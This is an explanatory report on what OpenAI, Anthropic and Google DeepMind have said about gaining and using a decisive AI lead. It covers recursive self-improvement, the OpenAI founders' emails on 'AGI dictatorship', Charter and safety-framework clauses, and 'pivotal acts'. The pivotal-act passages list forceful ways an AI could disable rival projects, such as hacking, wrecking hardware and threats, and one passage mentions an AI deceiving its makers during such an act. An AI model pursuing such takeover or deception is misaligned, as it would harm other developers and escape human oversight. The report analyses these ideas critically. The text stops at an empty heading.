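# What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said about gaining and using a decisive lead in AI

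## What is a decisive lead, and what is a pivotal act?

A decisive lead in artificial intelligence is an advantage large enough that rivals cannot catch up while it matters, so whoever holds it can shape what those rivals do. Since 2015 the leaders of three AI companies have written and spoken about such a lead, sometimes as a danger and sometimes as a goal. OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit in 2015, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, which grew out of a London company that Google bought in 2014, makes the Gemini models.

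Much of what the three companies say concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work a human can. There is no agreed test for whether a system qualifies. Superintelligence goes beyond AGI. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a system more capable than large organizations of people.

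A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time, though definitions vary. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) finds that some authors define the term by capability relative to other models, some also require that the model pose a danger to public safety, and some governments set a threshold for the amount of computing used in training. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses capability and sets no fixed threshold, because the frontier moves as the technology improves. Under that definition, a developer that stops improving its models will no longer have a frontier model once others advance.

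Compute means the chips and computing time that developers use to train and run AI models. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute, spending on hardware grows about 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same result to about a third. Together, these increase "effective compute" about 11-fold a year, which Genewein and colleagues round down to tenfold. At that rate, a developer six months behind the leader has about a third as much effective compute.

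In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination". A decisive lead can fall well short of that. For example, a company might be so far ahead that every competitor has to accept its terms, but still have to obey the government of the country it is based in.

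### Why a lead might grow

In most technologies, a lead shrinks because followers can copy what the leader had to discover. AI may be different, since a capable enough AI can do the research that produces a more capable AI. This is called recursive self-improvement. Better systems speed up research, and faster research yields systems that are better still and cheap enough to run in larger numbers. Genewein and colleagues explain that this loop could in principle produce hyperbolic growth. In exponential growth, the growth rate stays constant, but in hyperbolic growth it rises as the quantity grows, and the quantity mathematically reaches infinity in a finite time. They expect frictions to make growth level off long before that, though nobody yet knows at what point.

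An example with invented numbers shows how the loop affects a gap. Each developer's level of progress is measured in months of work at the ordinary human pace. Developer A is at level 24 and developer B is at level 18, so B is six months behind. In the first version of the example, both advance one level a month. In the second, a developer's own AI becomes good enough at level 24 to double the speed of its research, and at level 36 the speed doubles again. The same rule applies to both developers, but A reaches each level first.

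| Months from now | Equal rates: A | Equal rates: B | Gap | AI speeds research: A | AI speeds research: B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 18 | 6 | 24 | 18 | 6 |
| 6 | 30 | 24 | 6 | 36 | 24 | 12 |
| 12 | 36 | 30 | 6 | 60 | 36 | 24 |

If A and B progress at equal rates, the capability gap between them stays the same. If AI does the research, the gap quadruples in a year, and B would need two years at the old pace to make up the difference. The lead in time doesn't grow, because B still reaches every level exactly six months after A. Whether the lead is decisive depends on what A can do in six months with a system that B cannot match.

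This matters for the best-known argument that a small lead is enough, which *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) attributes to people who expect the first developer of superintelligence to dominate everyone else. They argue that once AI alone sets the pace of research, any gap can only grow, and ever faster, so the first developer to reach that point can turn a slight edge into an insurmountable one. The example supports the claim that the gap grows, but gives less support to the claim that it becomes insurmountable, because B would catch up if A stopped or hit a ceiling. To make its lead permanent, A has to use its advantage for something besides research, such as buying up the supply of chips or disabling B's project.

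Bostrom's 2014 book contains a scenario of the second kind. One project starts six months ahead of the next. Each project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to a crossover point, where the AI contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. Each then needs three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader gets there three months before the follower reaches the crossover point, and can use that time to shut the follower down.

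All of this assumes that the loop works well. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models it with three quantities: the share of the AI's help that carries through the whole research process, the delay before an improvement speeds up research, and the rate at which further improvements get harder to find. Any of the three can keep the loop from working well. If the problems above level 24 were twice as hard as those below, doubling research speed would only offset the added difficulty, and A would gain no more in its first six months at double speed than in six months at the old pace.

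### What shrinks a lead

Bostrom's book compares when the leading power and its nearest follower acquired six strategic technologies, from the atomic bomb to the multiple-warhead missile. The gap between them ranged from about one month to five years, and espionage and published information often helped the follower.

Copying is the simplest way to catch up. Bostrom (2017) argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that if every developer had the same algorithms or source code, the main remaining differences would come from unequal access to compute and data. Open models spread the finished product as well as the ideas, because anyone can download them. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, warns that open models may help adversaries keep pace with the United States in some areas of AI research.

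Secrets also leak. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes frontier AI research in the US as vulnerable to espionage and sabotage, above all by the Chinese Communist Party. In the example, stealing A's model at month six would raise B from 24 to 36 overnight. Hiring spreads secrets more slowly, as researchers who change employers bring knowledge of which approaches worked and, often more useful, which ones wasted time. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs to copy its abilities. Access to those outputs can be enough, so a company that sells access to its best system also exposes it to imitation.

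These forces don't necessarily get stronger as the gap widens. Bostrom points out in his 2014 book that a follower too far behind may be unable to use what it learns, because the leader has moved on to methods or machines the follower does not have.

### Three uses of a lead

A developer can use a lead to earn money. Customers pay for the best model, and the revenue buys more compute and researchers, which helps the developer keep its lead. In the extreme case, a single developer monopolizes the benefits of advanced AI, which Bostrom treats as one of the technology's main political dangers.

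A lead can also give a developer time for safety work. Bostrom imagines a control mechanism that takes six months to design, build and test, and that nobody can start until the rest of the AI is finished. A developer with close rivals would lose first place to someone less careful if it stopped to do this work. Safeguards that reduce performance can also require a lead. If a safe AI ran a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, only a developer well ahead could run the safe one without losing its place. Pausing for safety work uses up the lead, so in the first version of the example, B catches up if A pauses for six months.

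The remaining use of a lead is to restrain others. Bostrom suggests that a frontrunner with enough slack might bring about enough global coordination to permanently prevent the launch of AI that is more efficient but less desirable. The leader has to still be ahead when it does this, so every month it spends on caution reduces the lead it has left for restraining others.

A developer that gains a lead for one of these purposes can use it just as well for the other two. Its stated reason for wanting a lead is therefore weak evidence of what it will do with one, and even weaker evidence of what later managers, or a government that takes over the project, would do.

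### Pivotal acts and pivotal processes

The case for restraining other developers rests on the idea of an acute risk period, the time during which some developer could build catastrophically dangerous AI and nothing reliably prevents it. One company building a safe system does not end this period, because another may still build an unsafe one.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that works on the dangers of advanced AI, turned the idea into a strategy. MIRI (2017) reasoned backwards from a good long-term future. It argued that humanity would first need a stable period in which to make large decisions without hurry, and that the acute risk period had to end before this could begin. MIRI expected that ending it would take some new technology. It thought the most likely way to get that technology in time was to build an AGI with the bare minimum of abilities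 needed to automate a small set of science and engineering tasks. To do this safely, a trustworthy project would need a lead large enough to spend a substantial amount of time on precautions. It would then use what it had built to remove the danger from everyone else's projects. MIRI added that no existing project met all its conditions.

People now usually use "pivotal act" to mean the step that would end the period. The term comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, and its original definition is much broader. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry on a website that explains AI alignment (the problem of getting AI to do what its makers intend), applies the term to actions that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". The distant date is meant to exclude smaller improvements, such as curing cancer or making a billion dollars on the stock market. The entry compares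 AI development to dealing from a deck in which red aces are good superintelligences and black aces are disastrous ones. Raising the share of aces that are red from 10 to 90 percent would be pivotal, but raising it from 50 to 51 percent would not, though it would still be highly desirable.

Under this definition, a pivotal act doesn't have to involve force, or even contact with other developers. One of Arbital's examples is an AI that scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs the copies at ten thousand times normal speed, so that they can work on alignment without time pressure. Another is a large increase in human intelligence. Arbital also lists preventing all hostile superintelligences, and it considers a world government with strong monitoring of dangerous technologies a borderline case.

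The narrower meaning took over as the term spread. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* (2022) says the term caught on quickly after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021, and that most people seemed to have learned it from context without reading the definition. In common use it now means an action, usually imagined as the work of a powerful AI under one group's control, that lastingly prevents others from building AI that would destroy humanity. In *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022), Andrew Critch addressed the most forceful version, in which the first team to build safe AGI uses it to shut down every other AGI project. The methods he lists include hacking competitors and destroying their data, sending tiny robots to wreck their hardware, running mass media campaigns against them, and threatening them. Yudkowsky's shorthand for a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs" (the chips AI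 runs on), which he chose to be frank about how frightening such an act would be.

Critics such as Critch object that a company planning a pivotal act frightens its rivals into racing harder, and that the act would be an invasive operation by an AI that might be deceiving its makers. Defenders answer that any careless developer that keeps operating could still destroy the world, and that no mild step by a single actor would stop all of them.

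Critch's *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022) proposed reaching the same outcome through a pivotal process, in which many people and institutions together bring about the protective change. The essay's example is an "immune system" for the internet, made up of far better computer security and a network of devices that can use an electromagnetic pulse to disable hardware running rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but a pivotal process if several states and companies each built and installed a part. Critch thinks the process is safer, but concedes that coordination would be very difficult. Yudkowsky asked in the comments who would control the pulse devices, and what would happen to countries that refused to let anyone monitor their computers. The objection has force, because a plan carried out by many governments can still depend on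 coercing those that refuse to take part.

### Four questions for any plan

The exchange shows why counting participants is too crude a test. It is more useful to ask who acts, by what means, with whose consent, and how long the result lasts. These questions apply to the AI companies' plans, and an older case shows how much the answers can differ when the lead and the aim are the same.

From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. Bostrom's 2014 book describes two ways it might have used that monopoly to keep other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The first was to threaten a nuclear first strike against any country that began a weapons program, and to carry it out if necessary. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who favored a hard line of this sort. This would have needed no other country's consent, but it would have worked only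 as long as the United States stayed willing to strike again. The second was the Baruch plan, which the United States proposed in 1946. An international agency under the United Nations would have controlled uranium mining and nuclear technology, the United States would have given up its monopoly, and the permanent members of the Security Council would have given up their vetoes on nuclear matters. This treaty among many states was meant to be permanent, but it needed the Soviet Union's consent. Stalin saw that the other members could easily outvote the Soviet Union and its allies, and refused.

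## What did OpenAI's founders fear in private about a single winner?

OpenAI's founders feared that whoever built AGI first might rule everyone else. They said so in emails to one another between 2015 and 2017. The emails became public after one of the founders, Elon Musk, sued the company in 2024. Some are exhibits in his lawsuit, and OpenAI published others to defend itself. Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, was OpenAI's largest early donor. The other writers were Sam Altman, who then ran the startup incubator Y Combinator and is now OpenAI's chief executive; Greg Brockman, now its president; and Ilya Sutskever, who became its chief scientist.

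### Someone other than Google

On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and had concluded "almost definitely not". If AI was coming anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI". A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, the researchers would earn what a successful startup pays, and the project would support all regulation. Musk replied two hours later that this was probably worth a conversation. *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, published by the newsletter Internal Tech Emails, reproduces the exchange from the court file.

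Altman gave no reason for thinking that AI was unstoppable or for wanting Google to come second. His comparison to the Manhattan Project was apt in a way he may not have intended, since that project also began as a race against a feared rival, Nazi Germany, and left the United States with a nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949.

A month later Altman sent a fuller plan. The project would try to build the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment". Altman called this the distributed version of the future and thought it the safest. A foundation would own the technology. Although the plan aimed to spread power widely, five wealthy men would decide what to do when it wasn't obvious how to use the technology for the good of the world: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk answered, "Agree on all".

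By November the list had changed. In an email that OpenAI (2024) published, Altman proposed a board of himself, Musk, Sutskever and two outsiders. Under his proposal, nobody could release technology that might endanger humanity without the board's consent.

### DeepMind as the feared winner

OpenAI launched in December 2015 with a promise of openness. Within weeks, someone whose name is redacted in the court copy wrote to Musk that giving AI away could increase the danger. Sutskever partly agreed. He argued that if an AI's abilities increased suddenly (a "hard takeoff"), and if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware build the unsafe kind. OpenAI should therefore become less open as it got closer to AGI, in his view. Sutskever told Musk that the "open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from the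 finished AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", and Musk replied "Yup".

This was a large concession, because others can limit a developer's power by copying the methods it publishes. If the developer shares only the benefits, everyone else has to trust the people in charge.

Musk worried about DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis led. On February 19, 2016, he guessed that its chance of "creating a deep mind" would probably pass 10 percent within two or three years. Two days later, Brockman asked him how much to pay researchers. Musk told him to do whatever it took, because DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He wrote that a DeepMind win would be "really bad news with their one mind to rule the world philosophy".

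Musk didn't explain the phrase. "One mind" could mean a single AI system or a single person, and he cited no statement or plan from DeepMind to support either reading. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who reported to Hassabis, later called most of what the emails claim about the company "absolute rubbish", according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024). He said that he and his colleagues were simply scientists trying to understand intelligence and do good with it. De Freitas has an interest in defending his old team, but Musk was writing about a competitor, in an email about outbidding it for staff. Although the emails are good evidence that Musk feared DeepMind, they are poor evidence of its intentions.

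In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a magazine's fact checker on how a distributed future would protect people. He wrote that if many agents had about the same capabilities, they could keep any one bad actor in check. This is an argument against anyone, including OpenAI, having a decisive lead.

### The price of keeping up

By July 2017 the founders' plans had changed considerably. OpenAI's researchers had learned from training an AI to play the video game Dota 2 that they needed far more compute than they had expected. On July 12, Sutskever sent Musk and Brockman a list of what a company had to do to be "in the business of building safe AGI". It had to have the best results in the field every year, go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and then increase its hardware spending exponentially. He thought the total cost of reaching AGI might still stay under $10 billion.

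OpenAI also had to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". Sutskever was thinking of the chip startup Cerebras, whose design he considered well ahead of Google's. If the chips worked, exclusive access to them would put OpenAI "far ahead of the competition". With enough money, he wrote, the founders had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born".

Brockman's idea of many equal agents is hard to reconcile with Sutskever's idea of an overwhelming advantage. One could argue that OpenAI needed to get far ahead before it could distribute AGI evenly. Even distribution would then depend on OpenAI's choice, and OpenAI could change its mind.

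A week later Musk forwarded a news article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. He warned that the Chinese would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop". Brockman agreed and sketched three stages for OpenAI: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit company with its own hardware from 2018, and finally a "government project", with question marks for the date.

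### Who would control the counterweight?

The founders spent August and September 2017 arguing over who would own the for-profit company. According to messages between Brockman and Shivon Zilis, Musk's liaison, Musk sounded nearly immovable on holding 50 to 60 percent of the equity. He also wanted to be chief executive.

Brockman and Sutskever told Zilis what they wanted, and she passed it on to Musk on August 28. She understood that their only non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad agreement" that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. They would accept Musk controlling the company for two or three years if there was a guarantee that power would then be spread out. Musk called this "very annoying" and told her to encourage them to start their own company.

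Musk kept negotiating anyway, and on September 13 he proposed terms for the board. Investors in the first round, mostly Musk himself, would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", as new investors and independent directors brought the board to 12 or 16 members. On a board of 16, his four seats would give him a quarter of the votes, the smallest share he was comfortable with. He added that if everyone else they had asked to join the board was truly against them, "we should probably lose".

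These terms were milder than "absolute control" suggests, but they would have let Musk keep control indefinitely. He also wanted each new director to need the approval of all but one of the existing directors, so any two members of a seven-person board could block an appointment. Musk's four directors could therefore have kept the board at seven and held their majority. The three founders could have blocked appointments too, but that would only have preserved his majority. Musk's promise to give up control depended on his goodwill, and the email set no date for it.

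### The "Honest Thoughts" email

On September 20 Sutskever emailed Musk and Altman on behalf of himself and Brockman, under the subject line "Honest Thoughts". He said that he and Brockman had been about to sign when they realized they had never seriously considered what would happen if the company succeeded, because doing so had seemed "so hubristic".

Their main objection was that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had told them he did not want this, but they didn't believe he would hold to it, because the negotiation had shown them how much control mattered to him. For example, he insisted on being chief executive so that everyone would know he was in charge, while also telling them he hated the job. They expected him to find reasons to keep control as the company got closer to AGI.

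Musk had also argued that Sutskever and Brockman's greatest power was their freedom to leave. They disagreed, since a company that was really on track to AGI would matter more than any individual in it. This is a good argument, because the threat that the best engineers will quit restrains a startup's owner much less once the company's AI can do their work.

Sutskever wrote that OpenAI's goal was to make the future good and "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". He told Musk, "You are concerned that Demis could create an AGI dictatorship. So do we." He argued that it was therefore a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to, especially when they could design one that ruled this out.

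Sutskever and Brockman wrote the words about Hassabis, though some press reports attribute them to Musk. The two were describing Musk's fear and saying that they shared it. Musk's emails leave little doubt that he feared a DeepMind victory, but the word "dictatorship" came from his co-founders, who used it in a warning to Musk about his own conduct.

In the same email, Sutskever and Brockman told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgment because his reasons for wanting to be CEO kept changing. They asked him whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. They also admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their own decisions, and that this was why they hadn't pressed Musk on control earlier.

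Musk answered nine minutes later: "Guys, I've had enough." He said they could either do something on their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would stop funding it until they firmly committed to staying. Otherwise, he said, he was "just being a fool" who was paying for them to create a startup. He did not respond to the argument about dictatorship. Altman wrote the next morning that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

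### What became of the negotiation

The argument about control continued after the for-profit plan collapsed. OpenAI says in *The truth Elon left out* (2026) that Musk asked in October for two more seats on the nonprofit's board and a promise that Brockman and Sutskever would not quit for some time. They never agreed. Musk then proposed that Tesla absorb OpenAI, which its staff did not want.

On January 31, 2018, Elon Musk told his co-founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Greg Brockman replied that night with a plan for a major expansion, but with a limit on how hard OpenAI should race. He wrote that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies" and that OpenAI should make clear it was not willing to destroy the world in a "down-to-the-wire race". OpenAI made a similar promise in its Charter that April.

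Musk left the board in February. In December he wrote in an email that OpenAI had a zero percent chance of being relevant without a dramatic change, and that humanity's future was "in the hands of Demis". OpenAI blacked out the name when it published the email, but PC Gamer quotes the full text. In March 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit arm under the nonprofit's control, without Musk. In 2023 he started xAI, a for-profit company that competes with OpenAI.

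### From fearing a winner to founding a competitor

The founders reasoned roughly that someone would build AGI, and that whoever did so first might be able to dominate everyone else. They thought DeepMind was most likely to be first and didn't trust it with that power, so they concluded that they should build a rival that could get there before it. A rival on that scale would need billions of dollars, which meant having investors and owners, and someone would have to be in charge of them.

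The problem is in the second step. If the first developer of AGI can dominate everyone else, OpenAI could do so as well as DeepMind, and a new competitor changes who might become a dictator without removing the possibility. If rivals stay close enough behind to prevent this, Google coming first is much less frightening and there is less need to hurry. Sutskever and Brockman saw in September 2017 that the fear applied to their own company.

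A defender of the founders can reply that they didn't need to be certain of any of this, because even a fair chance that one developer would win outright was enough reason to add a competitor with better rules about who controls it.

That reply holds only if the rules are better, and the founders could not agree on whether they were. It also has a drawback, because a leader with close rivals has less time for safety work.

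The founders wrote much more about who should hold AGI than about what the holder should do to other developers. Altman wanted to use AGI to empower individuals, and Sutskever wanted to set the conditions under which it was created. Neither called for stopping other developers, as a pivotal act would.

### What the emails can show

Both sides in the lawsuit chose which passages to publish, and each accuses the other of distortion. One of Musk's filings quoted him as insisting on a 2017 call that OpenAI remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". OpenAI then released longer notes of the call, in which Musk asked how to turn the nonprofit into a company that was still essentially philanthropic. OpenAI's releases also contain long redactions, including one directly below Brockman's line about a government project.

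Brockman's private journal also complicates OpenAI's account. In November 2017 he wrote of Musk that "the true answer is that we want him out", and that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from him by converting it without him. OpenAI replies that Brockman was weighing whether to accept terms that he later turned down. In another entry that year, Brockman asked what would take him to $1 billion. He testified in 2026 that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Fear of a dictatorship and hope of a fortune were both reasons to want a for-profit company that Musk did not control, so we can't tell from the emails which mattered more.

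The most reliable passages are those in which the writers admit something embarrassing about themselves, as Sutskever and Brockman did about money. Claims about other people's motives deserve less weight, particularly in the "Honest Thoughts" email, which was also part of a negotiation.

### What the trial added

The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk testified that in 2015 Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI, and that "there was no counterbalance" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). He told jurors that he had intended his majority stake to shrink quickly as more investors joined, and that his co-founders "had gone back on what they had agreed", according to Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026). He believed they wanted as much of the company as possible for themselves.

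Altman told the jury that the founders started OpenAI partly because they "didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person", however good that person's intentions. He also described a "hair-raising" moment in 2017, when the co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control when he died and Musk said that perhaps it should pass to his children (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*).

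Altman added that Musk promised to hold control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman was a defendant recalling a conversation from nine years earlier, but Zilis's notes from August 2017 partly support him. They show that Brockman and Sutskever had asked for a binding guarantee and that the request annoyed Musk.

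The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the lawyers she suspected that many people "do not want to put the future of humanity in Mr. Musk's hands", according to Axios' *The death of AI idealism* (2026).

On May 18, 2026, after two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports. According to The Decoder (2026), which cites the verdict form, the jurors answered questions only about the time limit, so they did not rule on the allegations. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California.

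## What have the companies promised in writing to do if they, or a rival, are ahead?

In April 2018, two months after Musk left the board, OpenAI published a Charter with public commitments that addressed some of its founders' private worries. OpenAI still calls the Charter its guide to carrying out its mission. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and covers what OpenAI would do if someone else were about to build AGI first.

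OpenAI wrote that it feared late-stage development "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". In its stop-and-assist clause, it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before it did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements" but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as an example of a typical trigger.

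To qualify, a rival therefore has to be careful, close to AGI and ahead of OpenAI. The Charter doesn't define "value-aligned" or name anyone to decide whether a project qualifies, which leaves the decision to OpenAI.

### A rival meets the trigger

Suppose a rival announces a system that does most office work without supervision, outside experts give the rival a 70 percent chance of reaching AGI within two years, and OpenAI's best system is a year behind.

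OpenAI's managers would have to decide whether the rival was careful enough to deserve help, and they would have the most to lose from saying yes. They could refuse without lying, because any developer's safety record has something to criticize. They could also dispute the rival's lead, for example by arguing that an unreleased OpenAI model was just as close to AGI.

If OpenAI accepted that the clause applied, it would have to work out what "competing" means. On a narrow reading, it would stop training more capable models but keep selling ChatGPT. A broader reading would rule out selling ChatGPT too, because the revenue pays for chips and researchers that the rival could otherwise have had. "Assisting" could mean anything from sharing safety research to handing over OpenAI's data centers. The rival would also have to agree to the terms, and antitrust authorities might object to one large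 company agreeing to stop competing with another.

OpenAI could hardly have settled every detail in 2018, but its Charter gives outsiders no way to establish that the condition for its promise has been met, and no right to demand that OpenAI keep it.

If the clause did work, it would lengthen the leader's lead. A leader six months ahead of OpenAI and twelve months ahead of everyone else would have twelve months to spend on safety instead of six once OpenAI stopped competing. With OpenAI's help and no close rival, it would also have a better chance of a decisive lead. MIRI thought a project would need a lead of this kind before it could safely end the acute risk period. The Charter does not cover what the leader and OpenAI should do about developers who refuse to join them, so the clause could help create the conditions for a pivotal act without calling for one.

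In its Charter, OpenAI also committed to use any influence over AGI's deployment for the benefit of all, and to avoid enabling uses that "unduly concentrate power". This is much weaker than the "ironclad agreement" that Brockman and Sutskever had wanted from Musk in 2017. The word "unduly" allows some concentration, and the Charter doesn't specify how much.

### Is the clause still in force?

In 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* still listed the clause among the features meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome, along with a cap on what shareholders could earn. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it removed the cap and turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation (a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit).

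Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that the restructuring also brought a new mission statement without the word "safely". The omission is weaker evidence of a change in OpenAI's intentions than it seems, because the mission sentence in the Charter doesn't contain the word either.

In April 2026, OpenAI published a new set of principles that leave out the Charter's promise to yield. Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI "will no longer step aside". heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* found that the focus had moved from the Charter's concern with safety toward social and economic questions, such as who benefits from automation. However, the Charter stayed on OpenAI's website with the promise intact.

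There is a reasonable argument for dropping the clause. Altman wrote that April that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution was to share the technology broadly so that nobody has the ring. Promising to put OpenAI's resources behind a single leading project fits badly with that aim. But if this was OpenAI's reason, it could have withdrawn the clause openly.

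At least one writer has called on OpenAI to honor its Charter commitment. According to Feedbagel's summary, *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors*, the writer argues that Anthropic's safety-focused culture makes it the kind of project the Charter describes. But Anthropic would also have to be close to AGI and ahead of OpenAI to qualify.

### Anthropic's exceptions for careless rivals

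The stop-and-assist clause applies when the leader is careful. The companies address careless leaders in their safety frameworks, which list the dangerous abilities each company tests its models for and the safeguards it plans to use.

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or release models beyond certain levels of capability without matching safeguards. It allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, such as one where a rogue state was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI would help with the defense. Anthropic said it would consult governments before loosening its restrictions. The exception comes close to the reasoning behind a pivotal act, because Anthropic would relax the limits on its own AI to help stop whoever was building another.

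The October 2024 version widened the exception so that it no longer required a rogue state, as the comparison in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* shows. If another frontier developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It reasoned that its own addition to the risk would then be small. If it lowered them, it would also have to acknowledge the overall danger, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. The same wording appears in a footnote in the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*.

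The main text of that version was much stricter. If a model in training became as capable as one that needed stronger security, Anthropic would "pause training" until that security was in place.

### From a rule with an exception to a promise with conditions

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. The 2025 version had required safeguards but allowed an exception if rivals were careless. Version 3.0 separated what the company would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote that it "cannot commit to following [the industry-wide measures] unilaterally".

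Anthropic called this a collective action problem. It said that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It added that this had not yet happened. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

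Anthropic described its previous policy as a commitment to reduce risk "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". This wasn't quite true, because Anthropic had already reserved the right, in the 2025 footnote, to lower its safeguards because of what a competitor did.

An appendix to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains how rivals' conduct affects the company's duties. Version 3.4, which took effect in July, is the one in force in December 2026. The table gives the terms, and its last row covers the situation they leave out.

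| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of this kind | To match or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, and to delay until it can |
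| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close, and at least one competitor is careless or its safety is unknown | No promise to delay |

Anthropic has promised to use a large lead for safety, but only while the lead lasts. If a careful competitor is ahead, Anthropic has promised to match that competitor's precautions, but not to yield to it. The appendix does not cover using a lead to restrain others.

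Anthropic would also lose the most ground by pausing during a close race with a careless competitor. Even then, its policy sets some conditions for continuing. If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk across the industry, and justifies continuing partly by pointing to the risk from other developers, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain how that affected its decision. If the argument about other developers plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees Anthropic's mission, must both approve. In April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause even when nothing requires it to.

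In October 2026 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the company had voluntarily held back its Mythos model for four months (Constantin, 2026, *“I take responsibility”*). He was defending the "race to the top", Anthropic's phrase for getting companies to compete on safety. The delay is evidence that Anthropic will sometimes give up sales for safety. It is weaker evidence that the company would give up a lead, because a company can keep using an unreleased model for its own research.

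### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause on rivals to its *Preparedness Framework*, first published in December 2023. If another developer releases a system with dangerous capabilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also stay stronger than the other developer's.

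That last condition sets a minimum for OpenAI's safeguards, but the minimum depends on how strong the careless rival's safeguards are. If the rival has almost none, OpenAI could drop most of its own and still meet the condition.

Google DeepMind was vaguer in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the industry, because they would protect society only if all the relevant developers used them. Whether Google DeepMind itself adopted the framework's measures might depend on whether others did. This condition is broader than a clause about one careless rival, since it could apply before any rival had built something dangerous. The framework also lacked OpenAI's promises to announce a change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

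All three companies have therefore kept some freedom to do less if others do less. According to Semafor, Hassabis and Amodei have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

### When one careless developer excuses another

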